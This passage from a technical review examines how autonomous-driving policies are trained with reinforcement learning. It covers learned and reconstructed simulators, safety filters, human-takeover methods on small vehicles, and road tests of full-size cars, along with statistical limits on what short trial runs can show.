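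The design probably suits steering better than collision avoidance. The later footage always comes from a drive that continued normally, which pulls the generated scene towards a safe ending. When Goff and colleagues made the car swerve by half a metre, the generated video showed a smaller swerve. In this simulator, a policy can learn how to recover but not much about what happens when recovery fails.

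### Streets rebuilt from recordings

A developer can also reconstruct the recorded street in three dimensions. In *RAD*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) do this with 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a cloud of small, soft-edged blobs that a computer can draw quickly from new viewpoints. They collected 2,000 hours of human driving, selected 4,305 risky clips in dense traffic, and reconstructed each one separately. They trained the policy, which drives from camera images, in 3,968 of these scenes and tested it in the other 337.

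The driving policy first learned to recognise roads and vehicles, then to imitate human drivers. The last stage was reinforcement learning with PPO, which penalised the policy for hitting moving or fixed objects and for straying too far from the human driver's position or heading. Each of these events also ended the drive, because the reconstructed images tend to become noisy afterwards.

| Training after the perception stage | Collision ratio |
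|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.229 |
| Reinforcement learning only in the last stage | 0.143 |
| Four reinforcement learning steps per imitation step | 0.089 |
| Eight reinforcement learning steps per imitation step | 0.125 |

The best mixture collided in about 30 of the 337 test scenes, while VADv2, an imitation-based system from other work, collided in about 91. The scenes were chosen because they were dangerous, so these figures don't estimate the collision rate on ordinary roads. Comparisons with outside systems also favour RAD because it was trained in the same kind of reconstruction used for testing. Comparing RAD with its own imitation-only version better isolates the effect of the last training stage, but RAD has the same advantage there.

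The other road users in these scenes move by log replay, so they don't react to the car. Gao and colleagues list this as a limitation, along with poor rendering of pedestrians, low-light scenes and views the original cameras never had. Log replay may be a particular problem for the term in the training objective that makes accelerating more likely if another vehicle hits the car from behind. A real driver behind would often have braked, so the policy could learn to speed up to avoid collisions that occur only in replay.

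### Industry's learned simulators

Companies are now turning these research methods into general tools. NVIDIA offers AlpaGym, a framework that connects reinforcement learning to its driving simulator AlpaSim, which uses scenes reconstructed from real drives. The full public set takes up about 1.5 terabytes at roughly 1.5 gigabytes per scene, which works out to around 1,000 scenes. The supported policy is Alpamayo 1.5, a ten-billion-parameter model that takes in images and language and outputs driving actions. In each round of training, the model drives through the scenes, AlpaGym calculates a reward, and the training software updates the model.

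NVIDIA's example reward adds a point per unit of progress and subtracts 10 for a collision, 5 for leaving the road, and a small amount for distance from the recorded path. The guide explains how to confirm that training is running correctly and leaves developers to evaluate the resulting policy on their own scenarios. It therefore documents a working tool but doesn't show that policies trained with it drive more safely.

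Waymo's simulator can depart further from recorded drives. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* describes the Waymo World Model, which adapts Genie 3, a general video model, to produce both camera images and lidar data. Engineers can change the car's actions, the scene's layout and its traffic. They can also describe what they want in text. Because Genie 3 learned from a huge range of videos, the simulator can generate events, such as a tornado or an elephant on the road, that Waymo's fleet has never encountered in nearly 200 million driverless miles.

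Waymo claims that, unlike reconstructions, its model stays realistic when the car leaves the recorded route, and that practising rare scenarios prepares its cars better. The Decoder points out that the company published no benchmark results or independent evaluation with its announcement. A convincing picture of an elephant is also little evidence that the model correctly simulates how the elephant and nearby drivers move.

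Other developers report some results. *X-World 1.6* (2026) reports that policy training in its world model has run from start to finish, and that internal road testers noticed qualitative improvements. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports safer driving after reinforcement learning in its learned simulator, but the tests also used simulated scenes. A policy that exploits a simulator's errors can pass tests run in that same simulator.

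### Crashes missing from the logs

Crash footage from other people's dashcams can be used to test how well such models simulate crashes. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, tested two published world models, Vista and GEM, on footage of 100 real accidents. For each accident, the models received an image from shortly before the collision and the path that the camera car then drove, and generated what followed.

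When started half a second before impact, Vista generated a collision in 9 of the 100 scenes and GEM in 12. When the video showed no collision, it was most often because the camera car left its prescribed path or the gap to the other vehicle stopped closing. Sometimes the other vehicle changed course or vanished. The researchers call this survivorship bias, because the dangerous situations in ordinary driving data nearly always end without a crash.

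This would harm a policy in training more than blurred images would, because the policy could drive straight at another vehicle and seldom register a collision. Even a very large collision penalty would then have little effect. A filter that used the same model to check actions would also allow the manoeuvre.

The researchers then trained their own model on ordinary driving plus 6,194 crash clips, giving extra weight to the parts of the image that contain other road users. The model showed the collision in 86 of the 100 scenes. Its training clips came from the same collection of accident videos as the test scenes, which gave it an advantage over Vista and GEM, but the improvement is too large to dismiss.

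The model also generated false crashes in 8% of 50 uneventful clips from the accident collection and in at most 1% of clips from an ordinary driving dataset. Even small rates matter because real crashes are rare. If one clip in 1,000 leads to a crash, a false-collision rate of 1% means about ten false crashes for every real one, and a policy trained on them could become too cautious.

Better crash prediction led to better choices between planned paths. In 200 difficult scenes where two driving policies disagreed and only one succeeded, choosing with the new model gave a score of 0.783, compared with 0.637 for Vista and 0.959 for always picking the better path. In six trials with a real van and a pedestrian dummy, the new model ranked braking first at every decision point after the dummy started to cross, while Vista did so at only 30% of them. A human drove the van throughout, and the models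 only compared possible paths from the recorded images. The experiments also tested only choices between finished plans, which is easier than training a policy that can learn to exploit the model's errors.

Supporters of learned simulators can fairly point out that a few thousand crash videos removed most of a serious bias, without anyone having to program those crashes by hand. *CausalDrive* (2026) argues that a policy learns to drive defensively from "counterfactual crashes", which it can experience only in a reactive learned simulator and not from recordings alone.

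A sceptic would reply that the Wisconsin researchers could check their model against film of what really happened. No such film exists for actions that nobody took, and reinforcement learning constantly tries such actions. The theory described earlier allows training to start from an imperfect simulator if the developer has a correct bound on its error, but it's hard to see how to get one for a network that generates video of city traffic. At present, the case for learned simulators is much stronger for staying in lane and recovering from small errors, which the recordings cover well, than for avoiding collisions.

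Baidu presents its world model, Apollo World, as a way to test driverless cars. But the head of its world-model team said that each new version of the driving model still goes through over 700,000 km of road tests with a safety operator before it carries passengers (Gasgoo, *Is the World Model the Next Big Test*, 2026).

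## Small vehicles trained in the physical world

Some researchers train policies on real vehicles, mostly small, slow ones. They protect the vehicles with either a safety filter or takeovers, in which a person or an expert controller replaces the policy's action.

### A model race car with a supervisor

In one early case, a tenth-scale racing car learned to drive a track without crashing and without prior training in a simulator. Evans, Betz and colleagues (2022), in *Bypassing the Simulation-to-reality Gap*, started with a random policy that received 20 lidar distances and chose a steering angle ten times a second, while the speed stayed at 2 m/s. They cite earlier attempts at training on a vehicle, including a car that reversed when it was about to crash and another whose safety system needed too much computation for small onboard hardware.

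Their filter, which they call a supervisor, relies on a calculation done in advance. It needs a map of the track, divided into squares 2.5 cm wide, with 41 possible headings in each square. One square metre therefore contains 65,600 combinations of position and heading. At first, every combination on the track counts as safe. A simple vehicle model then predicts where each of nine steering angles would take the car in one step, and the algorithm removes every state from which all nine lead out of the safe set. It repeats this with the smaller set until nothing changes:

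$$K^{i+1}=\{x\in K^i:\ F(x)\cap K^i\neq\varnothing\}.$$

$K^i$ is the safe set after $i$ rounds, and $F(x)$ contains the states that the car can reach from $x$ in one step. The first round removes states from which the car must leave the track in the next step, the second removes states from which it must leave within two steps, and so on. After a few rounds, this also removes states in which the car is still on the track but too close to a wall to turn away. From every remaining state, at least one steering angle keeps the car inside the set.

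During driving, the supervisor predicts the result of the policy's action and looks it up in the set. If the result isn't there, a conventional controller steers the car back towards the centre line. The lookup is fast, but the method doesn't fully guarantee safety, because the calculation proves that one of the nine steering angles is safe and the conventional controller might choose a different one. The controller was good enough at 2 m/s on this track.

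Each correction gave the policy a one-point penalty and ended the training episode. There was no other reward, which worked because the speed was fixed. A policy that also controlled the speed might have avoided every correction by standing still.

The car drove 20 steps, stopped to update its policy, and drove on. After two laps, or about 800 steps, the supervisor rarely had to intervene. This took 80 seconds of driving, or about ten minutes including the pauses. For comparison, Evans and colleagues trained another policy in a simulator for 30,000 steps without a supervisor. They then tested both policies on the real car, without the supervisor, on the training track and on a smaller track new to both.

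| Measure on the real car | Training track: trained in simulator | Training track: trained on car | New track: trained in simulator | New track: trained on car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance per lap (m) | 65.7 | 61.6 | 18.8 | 17.3 |
| Lap time (s) | 35.5 | 32.5 | 12.8 | 10.1 |
| Mean steering angle (rad) | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| Total curvature (1/m) | 207.5 | 86.3 | 86.6 | 49.3 |

The policy trained on the car drove a shorter and much smoother path on both tracks. Evans and colleagues credit this to bypassing the sim-to-real gap, but their simulator results suggest another cause. The simulator-trained policy swerved even more in simulation, with a total curvature of 274.6 on the training track, so its swerving did not come from the transfer to the real car. The policy trained with the supervisor had a curvature of only 34.2 there. The two policies also learned from different rewards.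 Separating these effects would have required training a policy with the supervisor in simulation and then moving it to the car. The experiment is stronger evidence that a car can learn safely on a real track than that it learns better there than in simulation.

They also trained policies on four simulated tracks. Training with the supervisor took 6,000 steps, compared with 40,000 for ordinary training. When they removed the supervisor on one of these tracks, the policies trained with it completed an average of 95% of test laps, compared with 70% for ordinary training. These policies still crashed on an average of one lap in 20, so they need the supervisor even after training.

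### Learning from takeovers

A supervisor like this needs a map and an empty track, but a person can protect a vehicle in places nobody has modelled. Each takeover also marks one of the policy's actions as bad and demonstrates a better one. *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (Li, Peng and Zhou, 2022) uses this information in place of a reward. Its method, HACO, ran only in simulators, where a person with a steering wheel and pedals watched the policy drive and could take over at any time.

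HACO trains a value function to rate the human's action above the one it replaced. On its own, this backfires. Human driving gets high values, so the policy learns to provoke takeovers, and in one test it drove straight at the edge of the road. HACO therefore charges the policy a cost at the first step of each takeover:

$$C=1-\frac{a_n\cdot a_h}{\|a_n\|\,\|a_h\|}.$$

The policy's action is $a_n$ and the human's is $a_h$, each a pair of numbers for steering and acceleration. The cost is 0 if the two actions point in the same direction and 2 if they are exact opposites. With a flat cost of 1 per takeover, the trained policy never left its starting point. Li and colleagues suspect that human reaction time explains this. A person may take over just after the mistake, when the policy is already correcting it, and a flat cost then penalises the correct action.

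In one session of about 50 minutes and 30,000 steps, the person drove 8,316 steps, or 28%. The policy then reached its destination in 83% of test drives on new maps, about the same as soft actor-critic (SAC) after a million steps. HACO had about 30 collisions during training and SAC had 2,760, but much of this difference comes from SAC's longer training. Per 1,000 steps, HACO had 1.0 collision and SAC had 2.8. The MetaDrive roads were full of obstacles, but 30 collisions in one session would still be far too many for a real vehicle.

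Policies also pick up human habits. People tend to slow a vehicle down to rescue it, and HACO's policies drove slowly and often gave way at intersections.

A later method from an overlapping team uses simpler labels. In *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025) give the human's action a value of +1 and the policy's rejected action a value of −1. Most steps involve no takeover and so have no label. The values reach them through the usual consistency rule for a critic, without the reward term:

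$$Q(s,a)\approx\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a').$$

If $\gamma$ is 0.99 and the best action in a state is worth 1, an action that leads to that state after ten good steps is worth about 0.90. The policy can therefore learn to prefer actions that lead to situations it can handle. Without this rule, its success rate fell from 86% to 22%.

The −1 cannot be used as a reward, because a reward has to be paired with what happened next, and nobody knows what the rejected action would have led to. The +1 can be used, but the policy can collect it by driving badly enough to keep the human in control. When Peng and colleagues tried this, the policy learned nothing useful.

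Peng and colleagues also looked at what makes a policy tiring to supervise. A policy that chose its actions partly at random, as exploring policies usually do, made the car jitter, and people struggled to react when it suddenly headed for the roadside. They therefore removed the random element. People still had to drive for 14,600 of the 40,000 training steps, and there were about 77 crashes during training. The method also assumes that the person is always attentive and always demonstrates good driving.

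### From takeovers to campus roads

In *From Learning to Mastery*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) used these labels to train a real uncrewed ground vehicle. Their method, H-DSAC, was tested on the campus roads of Tianjin University, where the vehicle learned among pedestrians, cyclists and cars. The policy started with random behaviour and controlled both steering and acceleration. A human operator could take over with a switch, the steering wheel or the pedals, much like the safety driver in a full-size test car.

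An existing perception system detected obstacles and converted them into 240 distances, the format that MetaDrive uses. The policy received these distances rather than raw sensor data, along with the vehicle's speed, its position and heading in the lane, and the next 30 points on the route with instructions such as "turn left".

H-DSAC keeps the +1 and −1 labels, but its critic predicts a bell curve of possible values with mean $Q$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. A human action pulls the mean towards 1 with a strength of

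$$\frac{1-Q}{\sigma^2}.$$

For a mean of 0.2, the pull is 3.2 if $\sigma$ is 0.5 and 0.8 if $\sigma$ is 1. A takeover therefore changes the estimate less where the critic predicts a wider spread of outcomes.

For the first 10,000 steps, the vehicle's driving was close to random and the operator took over often. By 40,000 steps it could drive straight, though its speed still fluctuated. At around 50,000 steps it met more complex traffic and takeovers rose sharply, then fell again by 60,000. From 80,000 steps on, or about 2.2 hours of driving at ten decisions a second, it could complete the route without human help.

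The finished policy turned left while avoiding a pedestrian, stopped for another who was crossing, and got through a busy intersection on a second route it had not trained on. No other real-vehicle experiment in this section had such varied traffic. However, Li and colleagues describe individual drives and report neither a success rate over repeated trials nor a count of collisions or near misses on the road.

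The human workload is also uncertain, because the paper shows the takeover rate on the road only as a curve. In its MetaDrive experiment, people drove 14,800 of 50,000 steps, or 30%, and the training safety cost was about 32, counting 1 for each collision. The policy then reached its destination in 83% of test drives. Even if the share was similar on campus, the operator had to watch the other 70% closely. This is hardest at the start, when the policy is almost random and its next action is hard to predict.

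### Learning from a filter's corrections

SOAR-Flow, a later method from the same group, replaces the human supervisor with the control barrier function (CBF) filter described earlier, but training still starts with human demonstrations. For the real vehicle, a driver recorded 24 demonstrations of passing obstacles, 12 on each side, and the policy first learned to imitate them. It is a flow policy, a neural network that gradually transforms random noise into an action. Different noise can lead to different actions in the same state, so the policy can learn to pass an obstacle on either side, whereas a policy that averaged the demonstrations might steer into it.

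The policy's action is a target point for the vehicle. The filter predicts the path a conventional tracking controller would take towards that point and searches for another point if the path is unsafe. The tracking controller then sets the steering and speed.

Whenever the filter changes a target, the system stores both the original and the replacement, and later trains the policy to choose the replacement. But copying corrections only helps after the vehicle has got into a situation that needs one. A second neural network therefore estimates how much the policy will depend on the filter from now on:

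$$P=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\iota_0+\gamma\iota_1+\gamma^2\iota_2+\dots\big].$$

Here $\iota_t$ is 1 if the filter corrects the action at step $t$ and 0 otherwise. With $\gamma=0.9$, constant corrections give $P=1$, while a single correction five steps ahead gives about 0.06. Training penalises actions with a high $P$, which encourages the policy to move over early, before the filter has to intervene.

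The weight on both signals falls as the average $P$ falls. This matters because the filter's corrections are safe but not necessarily efficient. Once the filter rarely has to correct the policy, the task reward can lead the policy to faster paths that the filter also accepts.

The third part of the method prevents the policy from unlearning what it already does well. Too much of conservative Q-learning's pessimism about unrecorded actions can make good behaviour look bad as new experience arrives. An existing variant stops lowering an estimate $Q$ once it falls below $b$, the total reward that the vehicle actually collected from that state. SOAR-Flow makes this cut-off gradual by multiplying the downward push by

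$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{Q-b}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\sigma$ is the predicted spread of returns. If $b$ is 100 and $\sigma$ is 20, an estimate of 120 gets 84% of the full push and an estimate of 80 gets 16%.

### SOAR-Flow's results

Li and colleagues first tested SOAR-Flow in MetaDrive, where a conventional controller provided the initial demonstrations. Each of five runs then included a million steps of online training. In the table, safe success means the car arrived without a collision, a road departure or any other safety cost. For the learned policies, return and safe success were measured without the filter, and the correction rate was measured with it.

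| Method in simulation | Return | Safe success | Correction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed controller with filter | 350.0 | 100% | – |
| Imitation only | 309.1 | 70.0% | 3.33% |
| Online training on task values only | 278.2 | 42.0% | 37.11% |
| SOAR-Flow without copying corrections | 335.8 | 86.4% | 4.98% |
| SOAR-Flow without predicting corrections | 341.6 | 91.6% | 1.98% |
| SOAR-Flow without value calibration | 338.0 | 92.0% | 2.50% |
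| SOAR-Flow | 352.3 | 100% | 0.72% |

The third row shows the risk of relying on a filter alone. That policy trained with the same filter, yet it became worse than the imitation policy it started from and needed a correction in more than a third of its steps. Filters can also improve learning, as in the earlier drone experiments, but here the policy needed the additional training signals.

SOAR-Flow performed much better than imitation but barely better than the fixed controller. Its return was 2.3 points (0.7%) higher than the controller's, a difference of about one standard deviation of SOAR-Flow's results. The fixed controller also completed every test drive safely, so SOAR-Flow could not improve on that measure. Online training and testing used the same 20 scenarios, so these results are weak evidence of how the policy would perform on unfamiliar roads.

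The cumulative safety cost in training was 0.18 for SOAR-Flow and 18.22 for training on task values alone. These costs are hard to convert into numbers of collisions. A count of events averaged over five runs would be a multiple of 0.2, so 0.18 probably involves further averaging or scaling. SOAR-Flow's cost was above zero, so the filter did not prevent every violation.

Online training on the real vehicle alternated between a layout where an obstacle blocked a route used in the demonstrations and one where the vehicle had to drive a figure of eight around two obstacles. The final policy was then tested on a new layout, a right-angled bend with two obstacles. Each success rate in the next table comes from 20 trials, and the correction rate is for the blocked route.

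| Method on the vehicle | Blocked route | Figure of eight | New bend | Correction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed controller with filter | 100% | 95% | 85% | – |
| Imitation only | 85% | 65% | 55% | 4.31% |
| Gaussian-DSAC, an online method | 95% | 90% | 90% | 2.46% |
| SOAR-Flow | 100% | 100% | 95% | 0.68% |

SOAR-Flow also completed the figure of eight in 15.4 seconds on average, compared with 16.7 for the fixed controller, and kept slightly more clearance (80 cm against 78 cm). This supports learning better than the simulated returns do, because the policy became faster without passing closer to the obstacles.

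Li and colleagues call the tests without the filter "policy-only", but the tracking controller stays on. The neural network sets where the vehicle should go, and the controller, which is conventional software, computes the steering and braking needed to get there. The results therefore don't show that the network could control the vehicle by itself.

Li and colleagues also do not report how fast the real vehicle drove, how long it trained or whether it touched anything during training. Their physical tests are therefore evidence about the finished policy, while the evidence that learning was safe comes mainly from the simulation and from a theorem that assumes the filter can always find a safe action.

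### A learned trigger for takeovers

H-DSAC needs a person to notice danger, and SOAR-Flow needs a formula for it. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, use a learned estimate instead. In their method, SAGE, a group of neural networks forms a world model that predicts the next state and the chance of a safety violation. From these predictions, SAGE calculates a signal called fear:

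$$F=\beta\hat c+(1-\beta)\hat\sigma.$$

Here $\hat c$ is the predicted chance of a violation, $\hat\sigma$ is the model's uncertainty, and $\beta$ sets their relative weight. When $F$ exceeds a threshold, an expert takes over and drives for a short time so that control doesn't switch back and forth. The expert is a person, a set of rules or a separately trained policy, depending on the experiment.

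The threshold depends on a second signal, curiosity, which measures how far the model's last prediction was from what actually happened. Suppose the threshold can vary between 0.4 and 0.8, and fear is 0.5. On a familiar route, where predictions are accurate, the threshold stays near 0.8 and the policy keeps driving. In an unfamiliar place, the threshold drops towards 0.4, so the same fear level triggers a takeover.

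The policy then learns from the expert, with each demonstration weighted by $e^{Q_e-Q_p}$, where $Q_e$ and $Q_p$ are the estimated values of the expert's action and the policy's own. The weight is 2.7 if the expert's action is valued one point higher than the policy's and 0.37 if it is valued one point lower. The policy can therefore depart from an expert who is too cautious.

SAGE's main weakness is that a takeover depends on the world model detecting danger. The model's uncertainty is the average of the spreads that its individual networks predict, so it stays low when each network predicts a small spread, even if their predictions conflict. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that fear may be wrong when sensors fail or a situation is very unusual, and they do not claim that the method guarantees safety.

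In simulated scenes based on Waymo recordings, with other cars deliberately driving dangerously, SAGE collided in 13.2% of tests and SAC in 43.8%. In the field test, held indoors, a small vehicle with lidar had to pass through a narrow gap, go around a barrier, cross the path of an obstacle moving from side to side, and deal with one that approached head-on and then cut in.

SAGE reached the goal in all 80 trials, 20 in each of four tasks. HG-DAgger, which imitates an expert's corrections, succeeded in 70 of 80 trials, and SAC in 47. A conventional planner succeeded in all 40 trials with fixed obstacles but in only 18 of the 40 with a moving one. SAGE's lead over the planner is stronger evidence for learning than SOAR-Flow's narrow lead over its controller. In the task with the sideways-moving obstacle, the expert usually stopped abruptly. Over nine rounds of driving and further training,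 SAGE's policy learned to pass behind the obstacle instead.

But SAGE also used a simulator. Hu and colleagues built a full-scale copy of the vehicle and test area in Gazebo, matching the layout and the obstacle's movements. They do not say how much of the training took place there. The copy was probably simpler than a simulator of city traffic, and the field test is best read as evidence that a policy can keep improving on a real vehicle.

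### What 20 successes can establish

A run of 20 successes sounds convincing, but an unreliable vehicle could achieve it by luck. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the probability of $n$ successes in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that still gives such a run at least a 5% chance is

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

For $n=20$, this is 0.139, so 20 successes in 20 trials are compatible at 95% confidence with a true failure rate of about 14%, or one failure in seven trials. This limit applies to SOAR-Flow's figure of eight and to each of SAGE's four tasks. Pooling SAGE's 80 successes lowers the limit to 3.7%, but only for a mix of these four tasks in equal shares.

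For larger $n$, the limit is close to $3/n$. A developer needs 299 trials without a failure to show that the failure rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%. A single failure raises the number of trials needed. SOAR-Flow succeeded in 19 of 20 trials on the new bend, so its true failure rate could be as high as 22%.

Comparisons between methods are just as uncertain. On the new bend, SOAR-Flow succeeded in 95% of trials and the fixed controller in 85%, a difference of two trials. If the two were equally reliable and failed four times in total, chance would give SOAR-Flow at least this large a lead about 30% of the time. Its lead over imitation, 19 successes to 11, is much harder to explain by chance.

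The trials were also short. SAGE's 80 runs add up to about 515 metres and 20 minutes of driving. To show with 95% confidence that a vehicle has police-reported crashes no more often than the average American driver, a developer would need to drive it about 2.5 million km without such a crash. Small-vehicle experiments can't provide this evidence and aren't meant to, but readers can easily mistake their success rates for it.

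Crash-free training is even harder to evaluate. The 800 or so decisions that Evans and colleagues' car made while learning are not independent trials, because each state follows from the one before. Two laps of the same track are closer to two independent trials. A better test would repeat all of training many times, starting from a different random policy each time, because the early, erratic driving tests the supervisor most.

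### Low speeds and prior knowledge

The four experiments with real vehicles differed in what surrounded the vehicle and in how much their designers had to prepare.

| Experiment | Surroundings | Prepared in advance | Protection while learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evans and colleagues | Empty track | Track map, vehicle model, steering controller | Precomputed safe set |
| H-DSAC | Campus roads with pedestrians, cyclists and cars | Route, positioning and obstacle detection | Human operator |
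| SOAR-Flow | Course with obstacles | 24 demonstrations, vehicle model, tracking controller | CBF filter |
| SAGE | Indoor area with fixed and moving obstacles | Gazebo copy of the test area, expert | Expert takeover triggered by a world model |

Low speed made protection much easier. SAGE's vehicle averaged between 0.35 and 0.46 m/s, which is slower than walking. Braking gently at 1 m/s², it can stop from 0.46 m/s within 11 cm, so stopping is an adequate fallback almost anywhere. At the same braking rate, Evans and colleagues' car needs 2 m to stop from its top speed, and a car at 50 km/h needs 96 m. Faster vehicles also slide, but the supervisor's model omits this by resetting the slip to zero before each prediction. Evans and colleagues name high-speed racing and control of the vehicle's speed as future work.

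Their safe set would also be difficult to extend to traffic. It has 65,600 states per square metre for one car at a fixed speed. Adding a second car, anywhere in an area of only 10 square metres and at any of the 41 headings, multiplies this by 656,000, to 43 billion states per square metre. Letting either car change its speed would add more. SOAR-Flow avoids such a table by planning as it drives, but it then has to find a safe plan in time and predict how each obstacle will move.

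All four vehicles learned with the help of prior knowledge, even those that never used a simulator. The designers of the filters supplied models of the vehicle and its surroundings, and H-DSAC relied on the operator's understanding of traffic. The models were far simpler than a high-fidelity simulator, and on an empty track a map and a basic steering model were enough. On the campus roads, where pedestrians and other drivers could act unexpectedly, a person who could take the wheel provided the protection.

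## Full-size cars: road experiments and company practice

The best-known experiment that trained a policy on a full-size car also relied for safety mainly on a person ready to take the wheel. Most later projects with full-size cars trained the policy elsewhere and used the car only to test it.

### Fifteen minutes on a private road

In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) taught a car to follow a lane on 250 m of private road. The car was a modified Renault Twizy, a 500 kg two-seat electric vehicle. The policy started with random parameters. Its inputs were the image from one forward-facing camera, the car's speed and its steering angle, and its outputs were a steering angle and a target speed.

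The reward was forward speed, and an episode ended when the safety driver intervened, so total reward was highest when the car drove as far as possible without an intervention. No filter checked the policy's actions, but the episode also ended if the car exceeded 10 km/h, a speed from which it can stop within about 65 cm when braking at 6 m/s². After an intervention, the driver returned the car to the middle of the lane while the onboard computer spent about 25 seconds updating the policy.

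Kendall and colleagues trained one version on raw images and another with a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress each image into a short list of numbers.

| Policy | Training episodes | Training distance | Training time | Interventions in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | – | – | – | 34 |
| Driving straight ahead | – | – | – | 11 |
| Learned from raw images | 35 | 298.8 m | 37 min | 1 |
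| Learned from compressed images | 11 | 195.5 m | 15 min | 0 |

These are the best results for each version, so they don't show how often a training run would fail. Still, the policy that used compressed images learned quickly, completing the whole road after driving less than that distance in training.

The low speed provided much of the protection. The 11 training episodes averaged 18 m each, which a car at 50 km/h would cover in 1.3 seconds, leaving a safety driver hardly any time to notice and correct a mistake. Even at 10 km/h, Kendall and colleagues had to choose the exploration noise partly for the driver's comfort. Small random steering changes are easier to anticipate, but larger ones take the car into more situations it can learn from.

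They also point out that the reward becomes less informative as the policy improves, because interventions get rarer. Constrained methods have the same difficulty when collisions are rare. A policy rewarded only for distance might also avoid difficult manoeuvres, such as right turns in Britain.

Before going to the road, the team built a 3D simulator of random country roads and used it to choose the learning rate, the number of updates after each episode and the rule for ending an episode. The policy in the car got no driving experience from the simulator, and its mistakes on the road could still do harm. But without the simulator, the team would have had to find those settings through failed training runs on the road. The 15 minutes do not include the time spent on that search.

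Kendall and colleagues present their work as the first use of deep reinforcement learning (reinforcement learning with deep neural networks) on a full-size autonomous car. They build on a 2007 experiment by Riedmiller and others, in which a vehicle learned on board to follow a GPS path in an obstacle-free area.

### Ten policies from CARLA on real streets

In *Simulation-Based Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Autonomous Driving* (2019), Osiński, Jakubowski and colleagues trained driving policies entirely in CARLA and then tested them on a full-size passenger car. They cite a similar project in which Kendall and three of his co-authors trained a policy for a one-person vehicle mostly on synthetic images.

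Osiński and colleagues' policies received a camera image and a simplified version of it that marked each pixel as road, road marking or anything else. Only the network that produced this version was trained on real images. The policies controlled only the steering, while a conventional controller held the speed constant. Each policy trained on about 115 days of simulated driving. To make the simulated car respond more like the real one, the researchers measured the real car's maximum steering angle and steering delay and used the same values in CARLA.

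They tested ten models on nine routes with a total length of about 2.5 km, in more than 400 drives at 15 to 30 km/h. The models drove substantial parts of these routes without help. The test routes had moving cars and pedestrians, which the training simulator lacked, so the safety driver had instructions to take over whenever a situation looked risky. The share of distance driven autonomously therefore depends on both the policy's steering and the traffic during the drives. The policies had trained on simulated copies of four of the nine routes.

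Among the models that drove reasonably well, simulator scores were a poor guide to performance on the road. This is a serious problem for a developer who wants to use a simulator to decide which policy is safe enough to try. Osiński and colleagues found a better indicator by comparing each model's steering, frame by frame, with recordings of a human driving the same routes. The closer the match, the further the model tended to drive without help. They call this evidence statistically weak, and Goff and colleagues found evidence of the opposite when they later compared training methods.

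Some faults came from overlooked details. CARLA's first two maps have only double lane markings, and policies trained only on those maps did not respond to single markings. In another case, the reward was for following straight lines between checkpoints, but the checkpoints were so far apart that the line crossed a kerb on a bend. The policy carried this error over from simulation to the real car, and the researchers noticed it only when the car drove towards the kerb.

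Varying the weather and image quality more in training helped, as the model trained with less of this variation was the worst of the ten on the road. Random variations in steering response and delay did not help. Two models trained with them also did poorly, possibly because the variations did not match the real car's behaviour.

### Where recent policies learned

Most recent projects with full-size vehicles still train policies in a simulator or on recordings and use the vehicle only for testing or deployment.

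| Project | Where the policy learned | Use on full-size vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Goff and colleagues | World model trained on recorded drives | Driver assistance in 500 users' cars |
| *Sim2Real-AD* | CARLA | Driving without further training on the road |
| *MILER* | Simulator, with a billion training samples | Three laps of a 3 km track in each of two vehicles |
| *DriveZero* | Simulated scenes that start from recorded drives | Small fleet in city traffic |
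| Selim and colleagues | Recorded drives | Lorry on a snow-covered test track |

The *MILER* test is unusually demanding for its length. The track included hairpin bends, tall grass, gravel and barriers, and both vehicles drove it without human intervention at up to 33.6 km/h. Training took about 68 hours on a single graphics processor. But 18 km without an intervention is compatible, at 95% confidence, with an average of one intervention every 6 km.

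It is hard to find an experiment from 2025 or 2026 that, like Kendall and colleagues', had a full-size car learn by trial and error on a road. The closest is Li and colleagues' H-DSAC experiment, in which a campus vehicle learned from takeovers.

Reports of road experiments can make it hard to tell whether a vehicle was learning during the test. *A Safety-Oriented Self-Learning Algorithm for Autonomous Driving* (2024) and *A Safe Self-evolution Algorithm for Autonomous Driving* (2024) both describe methods designed to keep improving and report experiments on real vehicles. Such experiments show that the resulting policy can drive the vehicle, but they don't by themselves show that the vehicle was learning at the time.

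### A barrier condition over several steps

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based Constrained Reinforcement Learning using Generalized Control Barrier Function*, took on a harder task than lane following, which was to cross an intersection among other vehicles. They extended the barrier condition described earlier from one step to $m$ steps:

$$h_{t+m}\ge\rho^m h_t.$$

The extension deals with the delay between an action and its effect on distance. If a vehicle model calculates the next position from the current speed, braking now changes the speed at the next step and the position only at the step after that. The current action would not affect whether the car met a condition on the next position, so the policy could learn nothing from that condition. In the basic version, Ma and colleagues set $m$ to 3 and $\rho$ to 0.7, so a margin of 10 must still be at least 3.4 three steps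 later.

This barrier condition acts only on training updates and doesn't block individual actions, as one in a filter would. The table shows the average size of violations per drive in simulated training, measured by how far the car intruded on the required distances.

| Method | Average violation |
|---|---|
| Constrained policy optimisation, without a vehicle model | 0.646 |
| Vehicle model with an ordinary distance constraint | 0.493 |
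| Vehicle model with the barrier condition | 0.374 |
| The same, with an adjustable $\rho$ | 0.169 |

The last version starts with a strict $\rho$ of 0.9 and lowers it when violations become too large. Lowering $\rho$ can produce a safer policy, even though it lets the car use up its margin faster. This is because a very strict condition often rules out every change to the policy, and the algorithm then has to make a recovery update instead.

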